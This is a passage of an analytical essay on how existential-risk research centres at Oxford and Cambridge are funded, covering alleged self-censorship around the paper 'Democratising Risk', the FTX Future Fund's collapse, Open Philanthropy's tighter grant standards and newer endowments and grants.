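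Cremer withheld the scholars' names to protect their privacy, so the allegation depends on the authors' word. Some of the resistance was certainly on academic grounds. Commenters on the post complained that the paper covered too much and asserted things it should have argued for. One asked why it left out the case for developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. The authors answered that they were listing open questions across a whole field and could not address every counterargument. They reported that Ó hÉigeartaigh had called an earlier draft polemical. They said he had also advised them to concentrate on one section and to compare the approach with its alternatives, and they found this advice contradictory.

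Another commenter suggested that a senior colleague might have warned a junior researcher about funding because that was easier than saying the work was bad. The commenter presented this through a fictional story about a different charity and offered no evidence for it. If something like this happened, the warnings would be poor evidence even of what senior scholars believed about funders.

### From punishment to self-censorship

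Several grantmakers replied publicly. MacAskill was sorry that the authors had had to worry about funding, and offered to fund in-depth criticism of effective altruism, longtermism or the practical conclusions people drew from them. A grantmaker others in the discussion called Nick wrote that the criticisms "wouldn't count as a black mark" in his funding decisions. Someone from Open Philanthropy agreed, and said that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which distributes donations within the movement, also wanted to fund critiques. These promises were easy to make once the paper was out, but they were public, so the whole community would see if a funder broke one.

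Aaron Gertler gave the fullest defence of the funders. He had worked for three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism, the movement's coordinating body, and was about to join Open Philanthropy. He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had kept funding FHI, which had dozens of researchers, and thought it "inconceivable" that one paper would end that funding. CSER did not appear in Open Philanthropy's grants database, so there was no grant to cut. Open Philanthropy had also funded dozens of AI organisations, and Gertler assumed that some of the hundreds of people in them had already written things that went against its agenda. He had looked hard for a "smoking gun" and found only vague accusations. He admitted that he was more trusting than most people and might not have seen everything that happened in private, and that others had made good points about the dangers of centralised funding.

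Gertler's argument gives good reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy would abandon an institute over one paper. It is less reassuring about individual researchers, because a funder can keep funding an institute and still turn down a critic who later applies for a personal grant.

Cremer agreed with much of it. She and Kemp had asked the senior scholars for evidence and found their reasons unconvincing, and her experience with Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite of what the scholars feared. But the people who feared this had influence over junior researchers' funding and posts, and they "acted on that assumption". She wrote that even if Open Philanthropy behaved well, people lower in the hierarchy could do harm by acting as if it would not.

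Her answer shifted the complaint from a donor that might punish critics to self-censorship, which senior researchers tried to impose on their juniors. This can happen even when the funder is tolerant. When one donor pays for most of a field, cautious researchers will tend to assume it is vindictive, because they would lose only a paper if they were wrong but could lose a career by wrongly assuming it was tolerant. Gertler's evidence about how Open Philanthropy behaved therefore does not answer this version of the complaint. Open Philanthropy could still address the problem, for example by visibly funding critics.

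In this case the pressure failed, because the authors published. If similar pressure worked elsewhere, it would have left no paper to argue about.

### Other accounts of fear

After Cremer's first post and the paper, a dozen effective altruists wrote to her privately to thank her or to admit that they had been afraid to speak. Vox printed extracts from several messages. Most of these writers described fear, but one alleged punishment, saying that they had criticised the system and "someone decided I was a troublemaker that should not be funded". The message gives no name, funder or date, so nobody else can check whether the decision had another reason. When Milan Griffes (2023) posted the Vox article for discussion, Jan Kulveit, who had led FHI's pandemic forecasting, attacked its reasoning about financial risk but did not dispute Cremer's account of the pressure.

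*It's been a rough few months, hasn't it?* is an anonymous critique of effective altruism whose writers also described pressure to stay silent. They expected many effective altruists to agree with them but keep quiet to protect their careers and their "likelihood of ever getting funded again". When a commenter doubted that the movement was hostile to criticism, the writers answered that a chilling effect leaves few examples because people do not publish the work, and that critics with orthodox views run less risk. That is reasonable, but it makes their claim very hard to disprove. The commenter replied that it was circular to publish anonymously and then treat the anonymity as proof of danger, and cited Leopold Aschenbrenner as a counterexample, since he had criticised the movement's views on economic growth as a teenager and been richly rewarded.

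Émile Torres, a philosopher and prominent critic of longtermism, made a broader accusation in July 2021, writing that numerous people had told stories of being "intimidated, silenced, or 'canceled'". Gertler replied that Torres claimed to have gathered such reports for months, yet described only one specific incident of this kind in the resulting article, in which a moderator deleted a Facebook post in 2013. Gertler said the moderator later came to see the deletion as a mistake. Other effective altruists said that they had found the movement fond of debate, though other people may have had different experiences.

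Torres had also worked with Kemp on a very early draft of what became "Democratising Risk", and some people wondered whether this explained the hostility to it. Cremer, commenting later as CarlaZoeC, denied this, saying that the objections she had reported came from people who did not know Torres had been involved. She said the collaboration ended because she and Kemp wanted a different tone and content, and because Torres had already published large parts of the draft as a short book. Nobody had told her to drop Torres, but she did not know whether anyone had told Kemp to. Another reason for the split concerned readers rather than funders, as she expected many effective altruists to dismiss a paper with Torres's name on it.

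### Evidence that could settle the question

An email or decision record in which a funder gave the criticism as a reason for refusing money would prove that the funder had punished a critic. A pattern in which critics lost grants that equally good researchers kept would also prove punishment, though less directly. But it is hard to judge which researchers are equally good. One commenter on Cremer's post thought that researchers who consistently made bad arguments should eventually lose their funding. Others replied that funders would struggle to tell a bad argument from one whose conclusion they disliked.

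Self-censorship would leave different evidence, such as drafts from which authors had cut passages because of a donor, or messages urging them to. Any written warnings that Cremer and Kemp received would be the most useful documents, even with names removed. An anonymous survey could show whether researchers at all three centres had dropped work, and why. CFI would make a good comparison because its core funding came from Leverhulme. If its researchers held back work as often as FHI's, effective altruist money would probably not be the main cause.

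### After publication

There is little sign that Cremer and Kemp suffered for writing *Democratising Risk*. Cremer wrote that effective altruists had "so far been kind towards me" and that people had become more aware of self-censorship. FHI was still funding her doctorate in January 2023, though universities seldom withdraw a scholarship halfway through, so a new grant would have been stronger evidence. CSER kept its access to donors connected with Tallinn, since FLI paid for the post of CSER's new director from 2023. *Democratising Risk* reappeared in September 2024 as a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk*, which lists Cremer as a doctoral student at Oxford and Kemp as a fellow of the Notre Dame Institute for Advanced Studies.

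In late 2024, an Open Philanthropy employee wrote that the organisation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with major premises of its work on catastrophic risks, including the premise that AI posed such a risk at all. A commenter accepted that Open Philanthropy worked with its critics but guessed that Moskovitz's own foundation, which supplied most of the money, would be less forgiving of public attacks on Moskovitz himself.

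### Proposals for protecting independence

Cremer wanted institutions to depend less on effective altruist and technology money. In her post, she also called for breaking up the largest funding bodies, paying for critical work, opening funding decisions to scrutiny, protecting whistleblowers and giving more people a say in grants. In February 2022 she took MacAskill a similar list that also included conflict-of-interest reporting. He told her that leaders' opinions varied. He said he would pass her follow-up email to his team, but she heard nothing more. *If EA community building could be net negative what follows* calls it surprising that her proposals got so little public discussion even after FTX collapsed, and says several of them, such as whistleblower protection, seemed obviously worth adopting.

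Some of the proposals were vague. One commenter asked who was supposed to break up a private foundation, and how. The case for more funders was stronger. If funders judged applications independently, a critic rejected by one could apply to another, and a researcher rejected by all of them would have more reason to doubt their own work. Funders who trusted one another's judgement would offer neither benefit. Having very different funders would have a drawback, because some would fund research that others thought harmful.

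Whistleblower protection would help people who suffer retaliation, but it would do little about self-censorship, because there may be no act to report. Long core grants from general research charities, such as Leverhulme's ten years of support for CFI, would do more, because researchers would not have to worry every two or three years about a particular donor's opinion of them.

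## What did the collapse of FTX change, and who pays now?

For most of 2022, existential risk researchers seemed to have gained a second very large donor. In February the FTX Future Fund (2022) announced it would give away at least $100m that year to improve humanity's long-term prospects, and could in principle spend up to $1bn. Most of the money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. By June the fund had spent $132m on 262 grants and investments, as Howcroft reported in *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (2023). Fortune (2022) put its awards at $160m by September.

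### A new donor with familiar staff

Nick Beckstead ran the Future Fund. At Open Philanthropy he had investigated the largest awards to FHI and a $429,770 grant to the University of Oxford for Allan Dafoe's research at FHI on the politics of AI. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill was also on the Future Fund's team, which the fund announced in the same month that Cremer took him her proposals for reform. A researcher whom Open Philanthropy had turned down might therefore have met similar judgements, and some of the same people, at the new fund.

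The Future Fund tried to spread its decisions more widely by giving more than 100 people their own budgets, from $100,000 to a few million dollars. It usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours. By mid-June these people had chosen 168 of the 262 awards, but those awards were worth only $31m. The fund's staff had chosen 25 awards worth $73m, more than half of the money. Another $27m went to 69 of the more than 1,700 applicants to an open competition.

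Some of the money went to criticism, which MacAskill had offered to fund after "Democratising Risk" appeared. The fund recommended $100,000 for a contest of critiques of effective altruism and $46,000 for one person to study criticisms of the movement for six months. But much larger sums went to the movement's own institutions. Fortune reported $13.9m for the Centre for Effective Altruism and $15m for the grantmaker Longview. It also reported that the fund supported groups with close ties to the fund's own board members.

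The three university centres do not seem to have depended on this money. A list of 112 of the fund's awards from July 2022 includes none to FHI, CSER or CFI as an institution, but two to people connected with them. Cecil Abungu, a visiting researcher at CSER, was to receive $160,000 to write a book on longtermist currents in historical African thought, and a student, Maxwell Tabarrok, $7,500 to spend a summer at FHI. The fund also recommended $100,000 for BERI, a charity that had supported collaborations with FHI and CSER, to hire an administrator. The 112 awards are fewer than half of those the fund had made by June, so there could have been others.

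### The collapse

FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's team resigned the same day according to Howcroft, or a day earlier according to Reynolds (2022), *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*. Beckstead, MacAskill and three colleagues wrote that the fund was unlikely to honour its commitments to grantees. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

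By Howcroft's count, university research projects had won more than $13m from the fund, about a tenth of its spending up to June. Korbinian Kettnaker had begun a doctorate in the philosophy of computer science at Cambridge that October, relying on a promised grant of $158,000 that had not yet arrived. His college gave him until 31 January to find other money. He could not, so he asked to put his place on hold and left the next day. He has no known connection with CSER or CFI.

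People who had already received their grants risked having to return them. Under American bankruptcy law, a court can order recipients to return payments made in the 90 days before a company files for bankruptcy, in this case since mid-August. Much of the Future Fund's money had probably gone out before then, but a researcher paid in September could have spent a grant and still owed it to FTX's creditors. In February 2023 FTX asked recipients to return its payments by the end of the month, without mentioning the Future Fund specifically. A lawyer told Howcroft that he had heard from about a dozen grantees, whose grants ranged from $100,000 to $2m. None of those he had spoken to had received a formal demand, and many planned to wait.

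### Why FTX did not cause FHI's decline

Oxford froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute had shrunk before FTX failed. The collapse removed a possible source of money, but FHI already had money it could not spend.

Open Philanthropy kept funding longtermist research at Oxford after FTX collapsed. In December 2022, a month later, it recommended £1.5m for offices that FHI shared with several other organisations, according to *Effective Ventures Foundation* by Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give. The money went to a charity outside the university. In 2023 Open Philanthropy also made two grants totalling $5.6m to the Global Priorities Institute, FHI's neighbour in the Faculty of Philosophy, so a shortage of effective altruist money is a poor explanation for FHI's closure.

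Donors' terms may have mattered more. The FTX Future Fund limited funding for universities' indirect costs, such as administration and buildings, to 10% of a project's direct costs, and said it was following Open Philanthropy's policy. One commenter on the announcement put universities' usual rates at 25% to 40% or higher. If Open Philanthropy applied the same limit to its 2018 award, the faculty would have received relatively little to pay for the administrators it needed to manage a fast-growing institute.

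### Open Philanthropy raises its standards

Open Philanthropy had no investments in FTX, but the collapse left it with many more applicants and less help in funding them. In November 2022 it paused most new longtermist commitments and announced that it would have to become more selective. It also cited a fall in its available capital over the previous year, partly due to a drop in Meta's share price, and growth in the number of people seeking longtermist grants.

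Open Philanthropy also invited the Future Fund's grantees to apply for replacement money. *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or building the longtermist community, if the fund had never paid them or if they wanted to set aside the money it had paid them for FTX's creditors or customers. Open Philanthropy said it would apply its usual standard, with some allowance for the value of continuity, and might reject a sizeable fraction of applications. It did not expect to insure grantees against demands for repayment. It later recorded $753,162 to help individual grantees change careers, a figure that excludes separate grants to organisations.

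The pause lasted until about the end of December. To set a new standard, Open Philanthropy's staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants it had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders. They divided the ranking into tiers and compared the cost of funding each tier with what they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. They decided to fund everything in the top four tiers and to fund the fifth under certain conditions. By value, about 40% of Open Philanthropy's own recent grants would have qualified under the top four tiers, and about 70% with the fifth included. Open Philanthropy called the exercise "very messy" and said it had relied heavily on intuition.

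Despite the higher standard, Open Philanthropy expected its longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because the collapse had left so many good projects without a funder. Its total giving had nearly doubled over two years to more than $750m a year by the time its chief executive, Alexander Berger, reviewed its work in 2023. That figure includes global health and other causes, so it does not show how much existential risk research received.

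Several people asked Open Philanthropy to publish the ranking, or at least to tell grantees privately where they stood. Others thought this would take too much staff time, damage relationships with grantees and give a false impression of precision. The question mattered more after the Future Fund shut down, because a rejected researcher had one fewer large funder to try. Open Philanthropy had noticed that strong applicants sometimes underestimated their chances, and it encouraged people to apply despite the new standard.

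CSER had no Open Philanthropy grant to lose. Its second grant from the Templeton foundation ended in November 2022, the month FTX failed, and that probably affected CSER more than the collapse did.

### Who pays at Cambridge

CSER's next large gift was a $1m grant from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), which Tallinn had co-founded. FLI published details of the grant in July 2023. It paid for a five-year director's post, which the historian Matthew Connelly took up that month. According to the grant summary, CSER could not have recruited a director without FLI's support. This is the clearest acknowledgement that any of the three centres depended on a particular donor for a senior appointment. The grant was also about four times the total CSER had received directly from SFF and Tallinn between 2019 and 2021.

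Connelly left well before the five years ended. S. M. Amadae, a political scientist who studies nuclear war and collective action, replaced him, apparently in March 2025. It is unclear whether the rest of FLI's money now pays for her post.

By then CSER had found a more permanent form of support. Carl Feinberg, who made his fortune in software, gave what the University of Cambridge's *An investment in civilisation* calls a "multi-million-dollar endowment" for a Rees Feinberg Professor of Global Risk. The university includes the gift in its account of fundraising for 2024–25. Feinberg has no known tie to effective altruism. He came to CSER through his friendship with Rees, asked for the professor's title to include Rees's name, and listed pandemics, AI, nuclear conflict, climate change and solar flares among his worries. His interests are therefore closer to CSER's broad programme than to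 FHI's. But like earlier gifts from technology fortunes, his reached CSER through one of its founders.

CSER has also become more like an ordinary university department. It teaches a new master's course in Global Risk and Resilience, and the CSER page of Cambridge's Centre for Science and Policy lists an assistant professor in health security among its members. Cambridge advertised another assistant professorship, initially funded for three years, to start by September 2026. Teaching may bring in fees and give the university a reason to keep CSER, but it is unclear how much of the fee income CSER receives.

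Other funders now pay for projects too. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, a sample of research grants in the arts, humanities and social sciences, includes two at CSER. The Academy of Medical Sciences funds research on disease outbreaks in disrupted societies, and the Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropy, funds a study of the catastrophic effects of lethal humidity.

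It is less clear who will pay for CFI, whose ten-year grant from the Leverhulme Trust is ending about now. The Institute for Technology and Humanity lists an associate professor who directs CFI's master's programme and a university assistant professor who handles its admissions, so the university may have taken over some of the cost. But a university title is weak evidence of permanent funding, as CSER's three-year assistant professorship shows.

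The Institute for Technology and Humanity, launched in November 2023, brings together Cambridge's CSER, CFI and Centre for Human-Inspired AI. It has its own manager and handles recruitment for CSER's academic posts, whereas FHI had to hire through a faculty smaller than itself. This arrangement may protect the Cambridge centres from the administrative conflict that crippled FHI, but it also makes it harder to tell which centre benefits from a gift.

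Tallinn is still giving to Cambridge. SFF's latest known grant at either university was $280,000 of his money, which went to Cambridge itself in 2024 for the AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme, according to Longterm Wiki's *General support of AI*.

### Oxford after FHI

Within a year of FHI's closure, Open Philanthropy was funding related work in another part of Oxford, the Martin School, which had been FHI's original patron. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford* records a grant of £4,251,555 ($5,423,018) in March 2025 to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. It will pay for students, postdoctoral researchers and visiting academics over four years.

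The new grant is a little over £1m a year, about the size of FHI's whole budget in early 2017. It is earmarked for technical work on governing AI, which leaves much less room for research on alien civilisations or the long-term future in general. Open Philanthropy still funds Oxford's AI researchers, but it has not rebuilt the broad institute it once supported.

| Recipient | Funder | Amount | When the money ends |
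|---|---|---|---|
| FHI and others, for offices | Open Philanthropy | £1.5m | Not stated |
| CSER, for a director | FLI | $1m | After five years |
| CSER, for a professor | Carl Feinberg | Not published | Permanent |
| Cambridge's AI: Futures and Responsibility Programme | Tallinn, through SFF | $280,000 | Not stated |
| CFI | Leverhulme Trust | £10m | About 2026 |
| Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative | Open Philanthropy | £4.25m | After four years |

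### Endowments and renewable grants

A donor who endows a professorship has most of their influence before they give the money. Feinberg discussed with Rees and Connelly how best to support CSER, and they settled on a post in global risk. A university normally invests an endowment and pays the professor from the returns, so the donor can't cut off the salary if they dislike something the professor publishes.

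Researchers on renewable grants have to satisfy a donor every few years, which encourages self-censorship. They can also lose their funding for reasons unrelated to their work. When Good Ventures decided to stop funding several causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees for the "negative surprise".

An endowment protects only the work it funds. At a typical spending rate of 4% a year, for example, £3m would produce £120,000, enough for a professor but not a research centre. Amadae hopes Feinberg's gift will attract others of the same size, so CSER still has reason to please wealthy donors. An endowed post also preserves the donor's choice of subject for longer than a grant does. When a grant runs out, CSER can ask its next funder to support something new, but it will need a professor of global risk for as long as the endowment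 lasts.
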